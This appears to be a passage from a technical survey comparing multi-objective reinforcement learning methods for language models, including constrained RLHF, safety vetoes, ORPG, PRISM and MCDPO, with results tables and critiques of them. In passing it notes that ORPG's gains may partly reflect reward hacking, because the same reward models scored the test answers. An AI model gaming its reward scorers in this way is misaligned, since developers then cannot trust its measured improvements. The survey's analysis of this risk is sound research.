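where $\eta$ is a step size. If the minimum is 0.7, the average is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.02. It keeps rising, and reasoning counts for more, until the policy meets the minimum. If reasoning stays above the minimum, $\lambda$ falls towards zero. The adaptive weights of Yuan and colleagues also favour lagging scores, but they have no target.

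Safe RLHF, published in 2023, applied this approach to language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses constraints to keep each reward from rising past the point where it stops tracking quality.

A multiplier removes the need to guess one weight, but at any moment the policy still trains on a weighted sum, here $r_{\text{coverage}}+\lambda r_{\text{reasoning}}$. The constraint also applies only to the average reasoning score. If the minimum for reasoning is 0.55, the best mixture of the earlier answers D, E and F gives D (well argued but patchy) half the time and F (thorough but poorly argued) the other half, so every reader still gets an answer that is weak on one dimension.

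Such training can also be unstable. A slight change in the weights switches the best policy from D to F, so the multiplier can overshoot in both directions. A KL penalty makes this switch more gradual. Liang and colleagues describe constrained methods as often hard to optimise and unstable in practice.

A veto protects individual answers. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, use one to train a policy that talks to simulated dementia patients. A separate judge checks each conversation for safety violations, such as approving something dangerous. The advantage is

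$$A=\begin{cases}A_{\text{performance}} & \text{if there is no violation,}\\ -\lambda & \text{if there is one.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty that stays fixed during training. Good performance later in a conversation can't make up for a violation. Song and colleagues write that a conversation with a violation always gets a lower advantage than any safe one in its group, but this is true only if $\lambda$ is large enough. The performance advantage is the sum of five rankings, each from −1 to 1, so a safe conversation that comes last on all five gets −5. With a penalty of 1, it would rank below a conversation with a violation.

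A developer could use a veto in the same way for invented sources or fabricated quotations. A veto suits faults that a judge can identify reliably, because a false alarm cancels the credit for everything the answer did well. If every answer in a group breaks the rule, the veto removes all the differences between their scores.

### Separate gradients for each dimension

Computing a separate gradient for each dimension makes no difference if training simply adds the gradients up, as the derivation for weighted sums showed. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore clips each dimension's objective separately and adjusts the gradients to each other before adding them.

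Clipping limits how far training can push a token's probability away from its value when the policy sampled the answer. ORPG's limits are 0.8 and 1.28 times that value. Suppose an answer has an advantage of +1 for reasoning and −0.4 for coverage, for a total of +0.6. The table shows how strongly each method still pushes the probability of a token in that answer up or down.

| Current probability relative to the original | Clipping the total | Clipping each dimension |
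|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Between 0.8 and 1.28 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Above 1.28 | 0 | −0.4 |

Once a token's probability ratio passes 1.28, ordinary clipping removes the whole training signal for that token, including the part from coverage that would lower its probability. Separate clipping removes only the part from reasoning that would raise it, so coverage can still lower the token's probability. ORPG removes the coverage part too if the ratio exceeds 3. The methods differ only when two dimensions disagree about an answer and the ratio has already left the permitted range. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the methods are identical.

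ORPG then compares the gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, it reduces the influence of the longer one. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be their lengths and $u_1$ and $u_2$ their directions. The plain sum is $n_1u_1+n_2u_2$, and ORPG turns it part of the way towards

$$\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2,$$

keeping the length of the sum. The default amount is a quarter of the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For example, if the lengths are 9 and 1 and the cosine is 0.5, the longer gradient's share falls from 9 times the other's to about 7.4 times.

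If the gradients conflict, so that $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, ORPG removes the part of each that opposes the other. When one dimension has priority, it leaves that gradient $g_p$ alone and changes only the secondary one, $g_s$:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{g_p\cdot g_s}{\|g_p\|^2}\,g_p.$$

A policy that puts conclusions first could then still learn to cover more, as long as this doesn't directly work against correct conclusions. In every case, the final gradient is $\omega_1g_1+\omega_2g_2$ for some numbers $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, so apart from the clipping, ORPG trains on a weighted sum whose weights change at each update.

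Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on helpfulness and safety, and separately on mathematics with a length limit of 4,000 tokens. The results are averages over three runs.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematics accuracy | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.3% | 1,392 |
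| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.7% | 2,554 |

In mathematics, simply adding the separate gradients gave most of the improvement over GRPO, probably because the length reward was conditioned on correctness. In both versions with separate gradients, length affected the advantage only among correct answers, while GRPO and GDPO also rewarded short wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues made the same change to the length reward, AIME accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points without changing how the gradients were handled.

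Adjusting the gradients made a larger difference on helpfulness and safety, raising the scores by 0.40 and 0.21 over simple addition. Nearly all of this gain came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. Gradients never conflicted in the runs without rebalancing, so a version that only removed conflicts was in effect a repeat of simple addition. Its scores were within 0.02 of those from simple addition, which suggests that chance doesn't explain ORPG's lead. But the models that supplied the rewards also scored the test answers, so the gain may include some reward hacking.

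The method needs a separate gradient calculation for every dimension and memory to store the results. Fang and colleagues report 175 processor-hours for the mathematics run but no figure for GRPO, so the extra processing time is unknown. They also tested only two rewards. With three, the rewards for reasoning and conclusion might be compatible while both conflict with the reward for coverage, and Fang and colleagues don't explain how to resolve such a case.

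### Separate policies, combined at use

Liang and colleagues go further and train a policy for each reward. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy on answers that do badly on any reward. To write an answer, it combines all of them:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \frac{\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi_{\text{neg}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set the influence of each dimension, and a user can change them without retraining. PRISM combines the policies one token at a time by adding their logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes probabilities. This only approximates the formula for whole answers, because the probabilities at each step must add up to 1.

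Multiplying probabilities favours tokens that are fairly likely under every policy. With two equally weighted policies and no negative policy, the combined value is the square root of the product of the two probabilities. A token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 gets 0.1, and one with 0.2 under both gets 0.2. Ordinary averaging would rank the first token higher, at 0.26.

Running a full network for each policy would take a lot of computing resources, so PRISM uses one network with a different learned prefix for each. With three rewards and a negative policy, it still processes every token four times, although it can do so in parallel. Because the policies share a network, the rewards can still interfere with one another during training.

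PRISM's reported gains are uneven. On the science questions, its overall score with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was 62.7, against 45.0 for GDPO. Much of that gap came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder of the two tests, 81 percent of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26 percent of GDPO's, while accuracy was 33.0 percent against 28.4 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report a lead of eight points, but the individual scores in their table average to 65.9 for PRISM, 2.6 points ahead of GDPO. For Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led the best alternative by 0.6 points.

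Tool-calling accuracy fell from 36.2 to 34.4 percent when a shared positive policy replaced the separate ones, which suggests that the separation helped a little. GDPO reached 36.4 percent on the same measure.

The weights did give some control after training. Liang and colleagues used three policies, one each for correctness, format and longer reasoning, and gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each measure was highest when the policy for it had the largest weight.

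*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) puts separate heads on the policy itself. In Multi-Action-Head DPO, each head predicts the next token for one objective, and all heads share a backbone. DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Pairs labelled for reasoning, for example, would train the reasoning head and the backbone but not the coverage head. A user can pick one head or blend the heads' logits. These heads are much larger than those of a reward model because each produces a value for every token in the vocabulary. With a vector of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each head has about 600 million weights.

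Rewarded Soups, the older method, averages the policies' parameters, so only one network runs at inference. However, an experiment with image generators shows that this averaging can damage what the policies learned.

### One policy that learns from the whole profile

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with ordinary DPO. When people prefer the more beautiful of two images even though it follows the prompt less well, DPO makes that image more likely and so also teaches the model to follow prompts less well.

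During training, the MCDPO method gives the model the winning image on each dimension. If the first image won on beauty but lost on prompt, the model learns to favour it when given the request "win on beauty, lose on prompt", and to favour the second image when given the reverse request. After training, a user can ask for a win on every dimension or only on some. The model therefore receives the profile without the dimensions being added up, but the profile is coarse because it records only who won on each dimension, not by how much.

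Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human choices and four automatic scores. The table shows how often the trained model's images got higher automatic scores than the original model's.

| Method | Beauty | Match with the prompt | Average of six scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63% | 60% | 67% |
| DPO models for each dimension, parameters averaged | 64% | 56% | 65% |
| DPO on pairs without conflicts | 84% | 63% | 79% |
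| MCDPO, asked to win on everything | 92% | 58% | 81% |
| MCDPO, asked to win on beauty | 96% | 49% | 74% |
| MCDPO, asked to win on matching the prompt | 77% | 59% | 73% |

The last two rows show that the requests work, but they change prompt matching only within a narrow range. Much of the improvement over ordinary DPO comes from avoiding contradictory training signals. Removing the conflicting pairs raised ordinary DPO's average to 79 percent, and that model matched prompts better than MCDPO did. MCDPO has a clearer advantage when conflicts are common. When both methods were trained only on conflicting pairs, MCDPO averaged 77 percent and ordinary DPO averaged 59 percent. Four of the six scorers also supplied training labels, but MCDPO beat ordinary DPO on the other two as well.

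Conditioning alone didn't stop an easy dimension from dominating the others, so Jang and colleagues randomly hid some of the labels during training by marking them as ties. Without this step, beauty rose to 96 percent and prompt matching fell to 49 percent, even when the model was asked to win on every dimension. A language model could have the same problem with coverage and reasoning. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for text, though the policies of Gupta and colleagues, which take the desired weights from the prompt, are similar.

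### Someone still has to choose

One objection is that these methods only postpone the problem, because the user still gets one answer, which favours some dimensions over others. PRISM's derivation supports this objection. If each separate policy were optimal for its reward, combining them with weights $\alpha_k$ would give exactly the policy that is optimal for the weighted sum of the rewards, minus the penalty for failures, so different profiles could still tie.

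It still matters whether the trade-off is chosen during training or when the policy is used. Training with fixed weights applies one trade-off to every question and every reader, and it can destroy abilities. Once Yuan and colleagues' policy had learned to write short wrong answers, a user who cared only about accuracy could not have recovered the old accuracy by changing the weights. A policy trained for several trade-offs can give one reader a tight proof and another a broad survey, and either reader can ask for a different balance after seeing an answer.

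Letting users set the weights after training isn't always better, though. Most people will never change the settings, so the developer's default will decide most answers, just as fixed weights would. Users may also choose badly. Someone who wants to hear that they are right could turn down the weight on correct conclusions, and someone with worse intentions could turn down the weight on safety. Developers have good reason to settle those dimensions in training, with a constraint or a veto, and let users choose between things like depth and breadth.
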